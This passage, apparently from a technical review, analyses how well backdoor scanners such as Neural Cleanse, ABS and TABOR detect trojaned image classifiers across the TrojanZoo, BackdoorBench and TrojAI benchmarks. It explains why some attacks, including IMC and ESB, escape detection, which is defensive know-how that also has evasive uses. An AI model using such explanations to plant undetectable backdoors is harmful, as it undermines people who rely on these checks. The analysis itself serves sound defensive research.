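| Latent | Moves the internal features of triggered images towards the average for the target class | 2.12 ± 0.20 |
| Input-model co-optimization (IMC) | Optimizes the trigger and the model together | 1.66 ± 0.25 |
| Embarrassingly simple backdoor (ESB) | Adds a separate module that recognizes the trigger and overrides the prediction | 0.04 ± 0.02 |

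### How an average above 2 can hide missed models

The latent backdoor has an average index of 2.12, just above the detection threshold of 2. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the standard deviation of 0.20 describes the spread across models, about 27% of models with this backdoor would score below the threshold, which is 0.6 standard deviations below the average. Under the same assumptions, about 5% of BadNets models would score below the threshold, because their average is 1.66 standard deviations above it.

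The next table applies the same conversion to three scanners. The percentages are an illustration, not measured miss rates.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse: index (share below 2) | TABOR | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 (5%) | 3.26 (5%) | 3.02 (10%) |
| TrojanNN | 2.69 (7%) | 2.49 (16%) | 4.16 (5%) |
| ABE | 2.67 (9%) | 2.44 (2%) | 8.45 (2%) |
| Reflection | 2.48 (17%) | 2.32 (27%) | 4.10 (5%) |
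| Targeted | 2.44 (12%) | 2.15 (30%) | 15.55 (2%) |
| Latent | 2.12 (27%) | 2.01 (49%) | 2.88 (under 1%) |
| IMC | 1.66 (91%) | 1.89 (72%) | 3.15 (under 1%) |
| ESB | 0.04 (100%) | 0.89 (100%) | Not applicable |

The number of backdoored models a scanner misses depends on the spread of its scores as well as their average. ABS has a lower average score for the latent backdoor than for BadNets, but it would miss far fewer models with the latent backdoor because their scores vary less.

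The true number of misses could be quite different. If six latent models score 1.96 and four score 2.36, the average is 2.12, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and the scanner misses six of the ten. If nine models score 2.06 and one scores 2.66, the average and standard deviation are nearly the same, but the scanner misses none.

Pang and colleagues also do not say what the standard deviation was taken over. If it describes how the ten-model average varied between repeated experiments, the spread across individual models would be about √10 times as large, and the estimated share of missed BadNets models would rise from 5% to 30%. The BAN results fit 5% better, because Neural Cleanse caught all 20 BadNets models with the same dataset and architecture. The chance of that is 36% if the true miss rate is 5%, and less than 0.1% if it is 30%.

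### Comparing the scanners

TABOR and Neural Cleanse gave similar scores for every attack except ESB, as expected from two versions of the same search. TABOR's extra penalties raised the average for BadNets and IMC but lowered it for the other five attacks, so they had no clear benefit here.

ABS had the highest average index for six of the seven attacks it could scan, and it was the only scanner with an average above 2 for IMC. Pang and colleagues attribute this to its first step, the search for suspicious neurons. Raising an index that is already well above the threshold changes no verdicts, so ABS's score of 15.55 for the targeted attack does not make it six times as reliable as Neural Cleanse.

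DeepInspect trains a generative network to produce candidate triggers. Its average index never exceeded 0.76, even for BadNets. NeuronInspect compares heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Its highest average index was 1.28. Neither scanner would have flagged a typical backdoored model in these tests.

The DeepInspect result is odd because the patch it recovered for BadNets had a norm of 9.65, close to the planted trigger's 9. For the index to reach only 0.54 with a target patch that small, the patches for the other classes must also have been small, or have varied widely in size. Either the method or this implementation of it may be weak. A shared code base removes many differences between experiments, but an error in its version of one scanner affects every comparison with that scanner.

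### Why ESB and IMC scored so low

BadNets changes the weights of the classifier, while ESB leaves the classifier intact and attaches a small network that detects the exact trigger. In a BadNets model, a search that improves its patch in small steps can follow the gradient, because a patch that resembles the trigger usually has some effect on the prediction. The ESB module responds only to an almost perfect copy of the trigger, and until the search produces one, the model behaves like an ordinary clean network.

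The recovered patches fit this explanation. For ESB, Neural Cleanse returned a patch with a norm of 35.16 that did not overlap with the attacker's trigger, which had nine pixels and worked on every image. The backdoor had therefore created a much smaller shortcut, as Neural Cleanse assumes, but the search failed to find it.

ESB is easier to detect by other means. It adds a module to the model, so comparing a downloaded model's layers and parameter count with the published specification could expose it. Its trigger is also fragile. Adding slight noise to the input, or lowering the image's resolution and then restoring it, cut ESB's success rate by almost 90 percentage points, but BadNets' by only about 2 points or less.

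IMC adjusts the trigger and the model's weights together, so each can adapt to the other. Pang and colleagues suggest that the resulting backdoor distorts the model less and therefore has a lower anomaly index. The patch that Neural Cleanse recovered for IMC had a norm of 8.63, the largest for any attack except ESB but slightly below the planted trigger's norm of 9.

A rough calculation suggests that the size of this patch is only part of the reason. The ESB target's index of 0.04 places it almost exactly at the median, so the median norm in those models must have been about 35. If the BadNets models had a similar median, their recovered norm of 4.98 and index of 3.08 imply a divisor of about 10. With that median and divisor, a norm of 8.63 would give an index of 2.7, enough for an alarm. The measured index was 1.66, so the patches for the other classes were probably smaller or more uneven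 in the IMC models. Checking this would require the norms for each class, which Pang and colleagues did not publish.

STRIP easily caught the same IMC models. It examines incoming images instead of the model, blending each one with clean images and checking whether the prediction stays unusually confident. With a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 99% of images with an IMC trigger and 91% of those with a latent trigger, but only 7% of those with a BadNets trigger. Neural Cleanse did best on BadNets and, apart from ESB, worst on the IMC and latent attacks, so a defender would gain more from combining it with STRIP than with TABOR.

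### How well the scanners recovered the triggers

The planted triggers had a mask norm of 9. Each cell below gives the norm of the recovered patch, followed by its overlap with the true trigger. The targeted attack has no overlap figure because its trigger has no fixed position.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.98 / 0.55 | 5.63 / 0.70 | 17.74 / 0.42 |
| TrojanNN | 4.65 / 0.70 | 4.47 / 0.42 | 17.91 / 0.55 |
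| ABE | 5.84 / 0.42 | 5.65 / 0.42 | 17.46 / 0.31 |
| Reflection | 2.64 / 0.89 | 3.03 / 0.70 | 17.60 / 0.70 |
| Targeted | 3.53 / – | 3.67 / – | 16.00 / – |
| Latent | 7.52 / 0.21 | 7.65 / 0.21 | 17.29 / 0.42 |
| IMC | 8.63 / 0.13 | 8.69 / 0.13 | 17.67 / 0.31 |
| ESB | 35.16 / 0.00 | 43.37 / 0.00 | – |

Pang and colleagues conclude that Neural Cleanse and TABOR recovered triggers better than ABS, although ABS was better at detecting backdoors. They suggest that ABS rebuilds a trigger from the single most abnormal neuron, while the network may have spread the real trigger over several. That neuron is enough to detect the backdoor but may capture only part of the trigger. As evidence, they note that ABS had the best trigger overlap of all the scanners on the latent and IMC attacks, whose triggers seem to depend on fewer neurons.

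The ABS patches all have norms between 16 and 18, whatever the attack. This is probably due mostly to the ABS settings, which cap the trigger size at 16 and make the size penalty 100 times stronger once the norm passes 16.

The overlap of 0.70 reported for ABS on the reflection attack is impossible under Pang and colleagues' definition, which divides the number of pixels in both masks by the number in at least one of them. A mask with a norm of 17.6 has at least 18 non-zero pixels, so even if it covered the whole nine-pixel trigger, the overlap would be at most 9/18, or 0.5.

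All 20 overlap figures in the table fit a different calculation, which compares only the eight strongest pixels of the recovered mask with the nine planted ones. If k pixels match, the overlap is k/(17 − k), which gives 0.55 for six pixels and 0.70 for seven. Averages over ten models would be unlikely to equal these exact values every time, so each figure probably comes from a single model.

If this reading is right, there is almost no gap between the scanners. Neural Cleanse found one more trigger pixel than ABS on each of BadNets, TrojanNN, ABE and reflection, and two fewer on each of the latent and IMC attacks. Each scanner found 31 pixels in total across the six attacks. The claim that the best detector was worse at recovery therefore depends mostly on its larger patches.

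### Running time

Pang and colleagues timed the scanners on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000.

| Scanner | Time per model |
|---|---|
| NeuronInspect | 46 seconds |
| DeepInspect | 7 minutes |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 minutes |
| ABS | 32 minutes |
| TABOR | 70 minutes |

ABS took about as long as Neural Cleanse on these models, and TABOR took more than twice as long for similar scores. If the timings are for ten-class CIFAR-10 models, Neural Cleanse took three minutes per class. At that rate, a 43-class traffic-sign model would take just over two hours, and a face recognition model with 1,283 classes would take 64 hours without a shortened scan. Wang and colleagues' scans took only 14.6 seconds per class on an older graphics card, so a time estimate from one setup can be wrong by a factor of ten in another.

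### No clean scores and few other datasets

Pang and colleagues planned to measure false positives by taking the highest index of any class in a clean model. The caption of their results table mentions clean models, but neither the table nor the appendices include scores for them, so the false positive rate of each of the five scanners is unknown.

This matters most for averages close to 2. If clean ten-class models typically peak at 1.2, an average of 2.12 is useful evidence of a backdoor, and a lower threshold might catch the missed models. But that average is only weak evidence of one if clean models often peak at 2.1.

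The tests also covered traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and small subsets of ImageNet and of the VGGFace2 face collection, but the appendices report only how well the attacks worked on them. The published scores therefore cannot show whether Neural Cleanse works better or worse with more classes or larger images. Charts show, without exact numbers, how the scanners' scores on backdoored models vary with the architecture (ResNet18, DenseNet121 or VGG13) and with the trigger's size and transparency.

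The first version of *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2020) includes some norms for individual classes that the 2022 version leaves out. They come from a test of the unlearning repair. Before the repair, the Neural Cleanse norms were exactly 16.00 for all ten classes, so an anomaly index cannot be calculated.

After the repair, the patches had norms of 40 to 43 and sent only about 10% of images to each class, roughly the rate expected without a patch in a ten-class dataset. Pang and colleagues concluded that the repair had worked by Neural Cleanse's measure. But when they scanned the repaired models with ABS, they found a patch for every class, each with a norm of 16 and effective on about 94% of images.

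TrojanZoo concluded that unlearning tends to create new weaknesses. If both scans covered the same models, the results also show that the Neural Cleanse search failed, since it missed patches that were less than half the size of its own and far more effective. The paper does not give success rates for the recovered patches behind the main scores, so readers cannot check whether unfinished searches lowered those scores too.

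### Comparison with the 2019 claims and later releases

TrojanZoo supports the central claim of the 2019 paper for small patches. The average index was above 2 for both BadNets and TrojanNN, the two attacks in the original main test, and the recovered patches were smaller than the planted ones. But TrojanZoo does not support the wide margin that Wang and colleagues found, with every backdoored model above 3. The TrojanNN average was 2.69, and the BadNets average was so close to 3 that about 45% of those models would score below 3 under the same normal assumption. TrojanZoo's lower poisoning ratio may explain part of the difference, but Pang and colleagues did not vary the ratio in their scanner tests.

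The IMC and ESB triggers each covered nine pixels and worked on every image. These results show that a small trigger with a high success rate is not enough to make a backdoor detectable. The results do not contradict the 2019 measurements, because both attacks appeared in 2020.

The 2022 version of the paper added the standard deviations but left the average scores, recovery results and running times unchanged. The TrojanZoo project page and the page for a later TrojanZoo package refer to the 2022 paper and list no new scores.

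However, the search settings have changed. The paper's scans used a learning rate of 0.1 and 10 passes per class, while the BAN tests used 0.01 and 100 passes.

The project page also gives example commands that train a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, plant a BadNets backdoor in it and scan it with Neural Cleanse. Anyone who reruns them could also scan ten clean models and report the highest anomaly index for each, which would fill the largest gap in the published results.

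## What BackdoorBench measured

BackdoorBench covers more attacks and architectures than TrojanZoo, but it evaluates Neural Cleanse as a repair method. Its tables show how a model behaves after the defence has finished and omit whether the scanner flagged anything. Readers can partly infer this from the scores. If a model's scores are exactly the same before and after the defence, Neural Cleanse almost certainly flagged nothing. If attack success falls sharply, it flagged at least one class, though perhaps the wrong one.

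### The versions of the benchmark

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and Tiny ImageNet, with 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images poisoned. The 2022 version used the same datasets and poisoning ratios but fewer methods. Its settings and extra results are in Wu, Chen and colleagues, *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*. The last column of the table below comes from the BackdoorBench repository page.

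| | 2022 | July 2024 | Repository page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the code | 8 | 20 | 16 |
| Defences in the code | 9 | 32 | 28 |
| Attacks × defences evaluated | 8 × 9 | 12 × 16 | – |
| Architectures | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 | All eight |
| Attack-defence pairs | 8,000 | 11,492 | Public leaderboard |

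The 2024 total is about three quarters of the full grid of 15,360 combinations. Some combinations are impossible. A clean-label attack needs no false labels because it adds the trigger only to images already in the target class, so it cannot poison more images than that class contains. Each CIFAR-100 class has 1% of the training images, which rules out poisoning ratios of 5% and 10% for these attacks.

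The repository page lists the same 16 attacks as the January 2024 version by Wu and colleagues. It omits four attacks that the July paper includes, among them Adap-Blend, so anyone planning to rerun one of those four should first check that the code contains it. The later journal version of *BackdoorBench* reports the same 11,492 pairs.

The project also has a leaderboard with the result of every pair and a collection of models to download. A user picks the dataset, architecture, attack, defence and poisoning ratio, and gets the poisoned images and the trained model. The user can then scan the same models again with different settings, which would not be possible with the published scores alone.

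### From a trigger search to a repair score

The Neural Cleanse routine in BackdoorBench repairs a model only if the trigger search finds what counts as a real backdoor trigger. The repair is the unlearning of the 2019 paper, with the recovered trigger stamped on some of the clean images. The program then tests the resulting model on clean and triggered images. When no class looks suspicious, it skips the fine-tuning and tests the original model. (The 2022 supplement describes the repair as pruning, which means removing neurons, but the code documentation and the 2024 paper both describe fine-tuning.)

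The test measures clean accuracy, attack success rate and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their correct class. Attack success rate and robust accuracy can add up to less than 100%, because a repaired model may assign a triggered image to a class that is neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. If attack success falls from 95% to 2% but robust accuracy reaches only 40%, the model still misclassifies 60% of the triggered images.

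Wu and colleagues combine two of these percentages into a defence effectiveness rate:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Both falls are fractions, and a rise counts as zero. A perfect repair of a backdoor that always worked scores 1. When Neural Cleanse misses a backdoor in these results, it leaves the model unchanged, so the DER is 0.5. An average DER of 0.7 over many models therefore doesn't mean that the defence succeeded on 70% of them.

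A score near 0.5 can also mean that the attack never worked. If the trigger fooled the model on only 1.2% of images before the repair, even a perfect repair would score 0.506. A repair that lowers attack success and clean accuracy by the same amount also scores 0.5, so the three original percentages are more informative than the DER.

None of these measures records whether the scanner flagged the model as backdoored. Most of the methods the benchmark lists under detection look for poisoned images rather than backdoored models. Only Neural Cleanse and AVEA are marked as detecting a backdoor in a model. With the 2022 settings and ten classes, the trigger search accounts for 800 of the 900 passes over the clean images, but its result is reflected only indirectly, in the final model's scores.

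### Reading detection from two rows

The 2022 supplement has a set of results that shows both outcomes. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, once for each of six attacks. BadNets and the input-aware attack (IAD) have appeared in earlier tests. The other four work as follows:

- Blended is the Blend attack of the BAN tests, with a picture of Hello Kitty instead of random noise.
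- The label-consistent attack alters target-class images so that the model relies on the trigger to recognize them.
- SIG adds a wave pattern to target-class images.
- SSBA uses a neural network to hide a slightly different trigger in each image.

Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, which doesn't search for a trigger.

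| Attack | Before defence | After Neural Cleanse | After fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.6% / 94.1% | 36.1% / 11.1% | 42.0% / 8.8% |
| Blended | 96.5% / 99.7% | 44.9% / 3.9% | 41.4% / 7.2% |
| Label-consistent | 86.9% / 99.8% | 40.7% / 11.2% | 33.0% / 16.4% |
| SIG | 87.0% / 92.6% | 87.0% / 92.6% | 44.5% / 0.8% |
| SSBA | 96.3% / 97.6% | 46.2% / 8.2% | 45.4% / 7.6% |
| Input-aware | 92.1% / 96.3% | 43.1% / 7.8% | 89.6% / 25.1% |

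In the SIG row, clean accuracy, attack success and robust accuracy after Neural Cleanse all match their earlier values to two decimal places. That would be extremely unlikely if the model had been fine-tuned, so the scanner must have flagged no class as suspicious, though the reason isn't clear from the row.

In the Blended row, attack success fell from 99.7% to 3.9%. The model changed, so the scanner must have flagged at least one class, though possibly the wrong one. Training on clean images alone cut attack success to 7.2%, and it had also weakened the backdoors in the two Trojan Attack models of 2019.

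The damage to the model makes attack success even harder to interpret. After Neural Cleanse, the Blended model classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. A ten-class model guessing at random would assign about 10% of triggered images to the target class, so a badly damaged model might have an attack success rate of 4% to 11% whether or not its backdoor had been removed.

The last column, fine-tuning alone, is a control for the trigger search. Neural Cleanse lowered attack success more than fine-tuning alone did for Blended, the label-consistent attack and the input-aware attack, but not for BadNets or SSBA. The largest difference was 17 percentage points, for the input-aware attack, but clean accuracy there was 43.1% against 89.6%. These results give little evidence that the recovered triggers helped.

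More generally, a row can be read like this, provided that the backdoor worked before the defence:

| Scores after Neural Cleanse | What the row implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All three unchanged | The scanner flagged no class | Whether the search or the outlier test failed |
| Changed, with attack success still high | It flagged a class, but the repair failed | Whether it flagged the wrong class or recovered a poor trigger |
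| Changed, with attack success low | It flagged a class | Whether the class was right, and whether clean images alone did the work |

By this reading, Neural Cleanse flagged five of the six transformers (exact 95% confidence interval 36% to almost 100%), but Raj and colleagues found that it identified the backdoor in none of their four pure transformers. The two results may not conflict, because Raj and colleagues checked which class the scanner picked and BackdoorBench did not. The results for the input-aware attack (IAD) may not conflict either. Neural Cleanse caught none of the 80 IAD models in the BAN tests, all of them convolutional, but it flagged something in BackdoorBench's IAD transformer. Without scans of clean transformers, we can't tell whether the five alarms were related to the backdoors.

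In 2024, Wu and colleagues added a second score, the robust improvement rate, which replaces the fall in attack success with the rise in robust accuracy. For BadNets, robust accuracy rose from 5.7% to 33.6% while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 36.1%, which gives a rate of 0.35. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in the SIG model and left that model unchanged, so it gets 0.5, more than any of the five models that Neural Cleanse changed. That ranking is reasonable for judging the repairs, but someone who used the score to rank detection would put the model with the missed backdoor first.

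The SIG and label-consistent models also have a defect that can be found without a scanner. Both have a clean accuracy of about 87%, almost exactly nine tenths of the clean transformer's 96.6%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the 50,000 training images alters every image of the target class. The model therefore probably never learned to recognize that class without the trigger. Checking the accuracy of each class separately would reveal this.

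### Five random seeds

For their main results in 2022, Wu and colleagues fixed the random seed at 0, so each result comes from a single run. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 runs on PreAct-ResNet18 with five seeds. Results for most defences varied little, but attack success under Neural Cleanse varied a great deal. They traced this to the detection step, which they call "very unstable". Attack success fell sharply when the scanner detected the backdoor and stayed high otherwise.

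This is the closest thing to a detection result in the benchmark, and it changes how the averages should be read. Suppose a trigger works on 95% of images before the defence and on 1% after a successful repair. If the scanner detects the backdoor in three runs out of five, the average attack success is 38.6%, although no single run came anywhere near that value. When the outcomes split this cleanly, a reader can estimate the detection rate from the average:

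detection rate ≈ (A − M) / (A − R)

A is attack success before the defence, R is attack success after a successful repair, and M is the average attack success after the defence over all runs. Here the formula gives (95 − 38.6) / (95 − 1), or 0.6. The estimate counts any alarm as a detection, including one for the wrong class.

The five runs do not isolate the scanner's own randomness. Wu and colleagues also wanted to test the effect of weight initialization, so the seeds seem to have changed the backdoored models as well as the search. Some models may have been consistently detectable and others not, or the verdict on the same model may have changed from run to run. Repeating the search helps only in the second case. Scanning a single downloaded model with several seeds could distinguish the two.

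### Whether more poisoning makes detection easier

Wu and colleagues plotted how attack success after each defence varied with the poisoning ratio. Under Neural Cleanse, the curves first rise and then drop steeply. Both the rise and the drop have explanations that don't depend on the backdoor becoming strong enough for the scanner to detect.

The rise starts with attacks that barely work. These are the attack success rates before any defence, for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

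| Poisoning ratio | Poisoned images | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.2% | 56.1% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 50.1% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 500 | 74.7% | 94.9% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 88.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 95.0% | 99.9% |

At 0.1%, the BadNets model has hardly any backdoor, so low attack success after Neural Cleanse is not evidence that the defense worked. The model shouldn't count as a missed detection either. An evaluation should set a minimum attack success rate and exclude models below it.

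The drop at high ratios also appears with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, then fine-tunes the model. Neural attention distillation trains the model to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. None of these methods checks for a backdoor, so easier detection cannot explain their drops. Neural Cleanse ends with the same kind of training, so its curve could fall for the same reason even if its detection rate stayed constant.

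Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy poisoning makes the model fit clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more. They cite the label-consistent attack, where the backdoored model classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly at a poisoning ratio of 5% but only 92% at 10%. This may not apply to other attacks, because at 10% the label-consistent attack alters every image of the target class. BadNets poisons images from all classes, and its clean accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.3% over the same range.

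Random verdicts can also create a trend in single-seed results. If the scanner had a 60% chance of detecting the backdoor at each of the five ratios, independently, there would be a 91% chance that at least one verdict differed from the others. About one curve in eight would switch just once, from misses at low ratios to detections at high ones, even though the ratio had no effect. Averaging over five seeds reduces this problem. When Wu and colleagues did so, most of the curves kept their shape, but the results for Neural Cleanse still had large error bars.

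There is some indirect evidence that more poisoning does help a trigger search. Wu and colleagues trained models with one version of a trigger and tested them with others, moving the BadNets square or changing the strength of the Blended picture. As the poisoning ratio rose, a wider range of triggers generally activated the backdoors. A search that improves its patch step by step should benefit if imperfect copies of the trigger already have some effect. The higher AUC that Lukas and Kerschbaum obtained with more poisoned images is consistent with this. Neither finding is a detection rate for Neural Cleanse, so a benefit from heavier poisoning is plausible but unproven.

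The poisoning ratio is also a poor measure of how strong a backdoor is. In tests by Lukas and Kerschbaum, 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images were enough for a BadNets trigger to work 99% of the time, while in BackdoorBench the trigger worked 1.2% of the time with 50 images. At a ratio of 1%, the BadNets trigger worked on 93.3% of images in TrojanZoo and 74.7% in BackdoorBench. Wu and colleagues suspect that their small patch does not survive data augmentation, the random changes that training code makes to images. Their square sits in the corner with no margin, where random cropping could easily remove it. Two studies that both report "BadNets at 1%" may therefore have scanned backdoors of quite different strength, so readers need the attack success rate to compare them.

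### Datasets, architectures and clean models

The differences between datasets are just as hard to attribute to the scanner. In the supplement, Wu and colleagues found that the performance of most defences, including Neural Cleanse, could vary widely between datasets for particular attacks. But the strength of the attacks also varied. BadNets was weaker on CIFAR-100 and traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, and it was stronger again on Tiny ImageNet because the experimenters had enlarged the trigger. The Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests therefore differ in number of classes, image size and trigger size.

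Repaired models were also less likely to classify triggered images correctly when the dataset had more classes. Across all defences, the share of triggered images assigned to neither the target class nor the correct class was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by traffic signs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. This limit on repair can lower a defence's scores even if the scanner identifies the target class every time.

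The network architecture also affects how well attacks work. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, BadNets was especially effective on VGG19-BN, while attacks that use a different trigger for each image were generally weaker there than on PreAct-ResNet18 or ConvNeXt-tiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut connections in the other two networks amplify the backdoor's signal. A difference in attack success between architectures after Neural Cleanse could therefore have existed before the scan.

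The 2024 paper lists CIFAR-100 at 64×64 pixels, although the original images are 32×32. This matters when comparing mask norms across these datasets, because the norms grow with image size.

The supplement has full tables for CIFAR-10 at all five ratios, and the leaderboard covers the other datasets and architectures. Applying the test for unchanged scores to those rows would give the number of missed backdoors for each attack and ratio. Counting correct detections requires a new scan that records which classes were flagged. Every attack in the 2022 settings targeted class 0, so the check is simply whether the scan flagged that class.

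BackdoorBench's results can't provide a false positive rate, because every attack-defence pair begins with an attack. Wu and colleagues trained clean models to measure their accuracy, which was 93.65% for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The BackdoorBench repository page offers clean model files for download, so a user could scan those to measure the false positive rate.

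## What the TrojAI competition found

In the TrojAI competition, unlike in BackdoorBench, scanners had to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, so the results reflect false alarms as well as missed backdoors. Systems built on trigger inversion reached AUCs of about 0.9 on image classifiers. The original Neural Cleanse correctly classified 68% to 74% of the early models and was far too slow for the later ones.

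### How the hidden test worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the models and ran the tests. For each round it made a new collection of models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and divided it into three sets:

- a training set, which it published with the answers so that teams could develop their detectors;
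- a test set, which it kept secret and used for the public leaderboard;
- a holdout set, also secret, which could show whether teams had adapted to the test set through repeated submissions.

Teams uploaded each detector as a container, a file that holds a program and the software it needs. NIST ran it on a machine with one graphics card and no network access. A team could submit about once every 12 hours. Reese and colleagues explain that the test models were not sent out because people could have solved them by hand, and the programme was meant to produce tools that work without supervision.

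*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the time limits for the first four rounds. A detector had 24 hours for the 100 test models in round 1, 24 hours for the 144 in round 2, and 48 hours for the 288 in each of rounds 3 and 4. That is an average of 864 seconds per model in round 1 and 600 seconds in the other rounds.

Each detector returned the probability that a model had a backdoor, and the early rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy loss. Answering 50% for every model gives a loss of 0.69, and the target was half that, about 0.35. A detector that returns only two different probabilities, both well calibrated, must be right about 89% of the time to reach the target.

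A detector with a poor loss can still be useful. In round 2, an entry from Indiana University had an AUC of 0.71, so it ranked models better than chance. But its loss was 6.19, nine times the loss from predicting 50% for every model, because some of its confident predictions were wrong. NIST later made AUC the main measure.

### Why hidden models are a harder test

Researchers who test their own scanner usually plant the backdoors themselves, so they know the answer for every model and can adjust a setting or repeat a failed search. TrojAI teams could do this with the training set but not with the test set. Their code also had to handle triggers and classes that varied from model to model, without human intervention and within the time limit.

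Universal Litmus Patterns, for which Kolouri reported AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94, did much worse under these conditions. The method feeds learned images to a model and trains a classifier on the outputs. When Shen and colleagues trained it on 500 of the published round 1 models, its AUC on the hidden models was 0.59. They suspect it overfitted the training models, because the TrojAI triggers have little in common and the classes change from model to model. They were also promoting a competing scanner, so they had less reason to tune this one.

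The hidden models came from the same distribution as the published ones, so a good score shows that a detector works on new but similar models. It doesn't show that the detector will work on a model from an unknown source, which may be different.

### The image classification rounds

The image classifiers identified artificial traffic signs that NIST had pasted onto photographs of streets. Round 0, a trial round, had 200 published models, each with five classes and one of three architectures (Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 or ResNet50). Every backdoor made the model classify triggered images of any class as class 0.

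*Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) had the best round 0 result on the leaderboard in June 2020, with an AUC of 0.983 and a loss of 0.160 on the hidden models. Its precision was 0.9897 and its recall was 0.96, which a detector would get if it caught 96 of 100 backdoored models and raised one false alarm.

Cassandra computes universal adversarial perturbations, which are faint changes that make the model misclassify most images, and gives them to a neural network trained on labelled clean and backdoored models. The network also receives the most intense 50×50-pixel window of each perturbation and a measure of the perturbation's size relative to the share of images it fooled. Cassandra does not search for a mask and pattern for each class, so its AUC of 0.983, a record for a trained detector on five-class models, does not show how well trigger inversion works.

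Round 1 used more models of the same kind. From round 2 on, the models had more classes (one had 23) and more varied architectures. Some backdoors now affected only one source class, so a scanner also had to search over pairs of classes. Including the ordinary search for each class, that makes 25 searches for five classes and 529 for 23.

NIST also made some triggers work only at a certain place in the picture, and others only in a certain colour. To teach the model these conditions, NIST stamped triggers in the wrong place or colour on some training images and kept those images' correct labels. Many triggers were coloured polygons, but some were Instagram filters.

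Round 11, in September 2022, returned to image classification with models that had between 10 and 120 classes and up to four triggers. The architectures included ResNet50, MobileNetV2 and vision transformers. The scores below are the highest AUCs Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion, each with the same entry's loss.

| Round | Models: published / test / holdout | Team | AUC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
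| 1 (June 2020) | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| 2 (August 2020) | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | Purdue | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | Purdue | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | SRI | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 11 (September 2022) | 288 / 216 / 216 | SRI | 0.86 | 0.48 |

The differences among the first four rounds are too small to interpret. With 50 backdoored and 50 clean models, an AUC of 0.91 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06, and with 144 of each the margin is still about 0.03. Scores held steady as the models became harder to classify, but each round also gave the teams about a thousand new models to learn from.

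Trigger inversion did not produce the best results in round 11. The team PL-GIFT, which is not among the three that Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion, had 19 detectors that met the quality threshold they set for a later analysis. These detectors averaged an AUC of 0.959 and a loss of 0.260.

### Unmodified Neural Cleanse on the same models

Two groups ran Neural Cleanse on the published round 1 models and got nearly the same accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report 74.0%, and Shen and colleagues report 72% with an AUC of 0.73. Zhang and colleagues also measured 67.5% on round 0. About half of these models were clean, so guessing would give about 50%.

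This is one of the closest agreements between independent reruns of the method, and the result is well below the perfect score reported in 2019. Zhang and colleagues blame complex triggers and the difficulty of setting a good threshold for the anomaly index. Having only five classes probably made the threshold problem worse, because the outlier test had just four clean classes from which to estimate a typical norm.

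Shen and colleagues also ran TABOR, ABS, their own scanner K-Arm, and the 2019 paper's shortened scan, which drops most classes after a brief search. Each cell gives accuracy followed by AUC.

| Scanner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72% / 0.73 | – | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse, shortened scan | 71% / 0.72 | 51% / 0.54 | 58% / 0.61 | 55% / 0.55 |
| TABOR | 80% / 0.81 | 55% / 0.59 | 60% / 0.57 | 60% / 0.55 |
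| ABS | 67% / 0.70 | 62% / 0.57 | 71% / 0.56 | 79% / 0.55 |
| K-Arm, basic version | 90% / 0.90 | 76% / 0.77 | 79% / 0.80 | 82% / 0.81 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | – | 89% / 0.89 | 91% / 0.91 | 89% / 0.89 |

The AUCs are safer figures than the accuracies here. Shen and colleagues left out the models with filter triggers but kept all the clean ones, so clean models made up about 64% of the 3,231 models in the comparison. A scanner that labeled every model clean would have been about 64% accurate. This imbalance explains how ABS could reach 79% accuracy in round 4 with an AUC of only 0.55.

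Neural Cleanse has missing scores because it ran too slowly. It took 624 seconds per model in round 1 but more than 30,000 seconds in each later round, 50 times the limit. On the leaderboard it timed out in all four rounds. The text of the K-Arm paper gives Neural Cleanse an accuracy of 57% for rounds 2 to 4, but the results table omits this figure. At 30,000 seconds each, the 2,231 or more models in those rounds would have taken one graphics card over two years, so the 57% probably comes from a sample.

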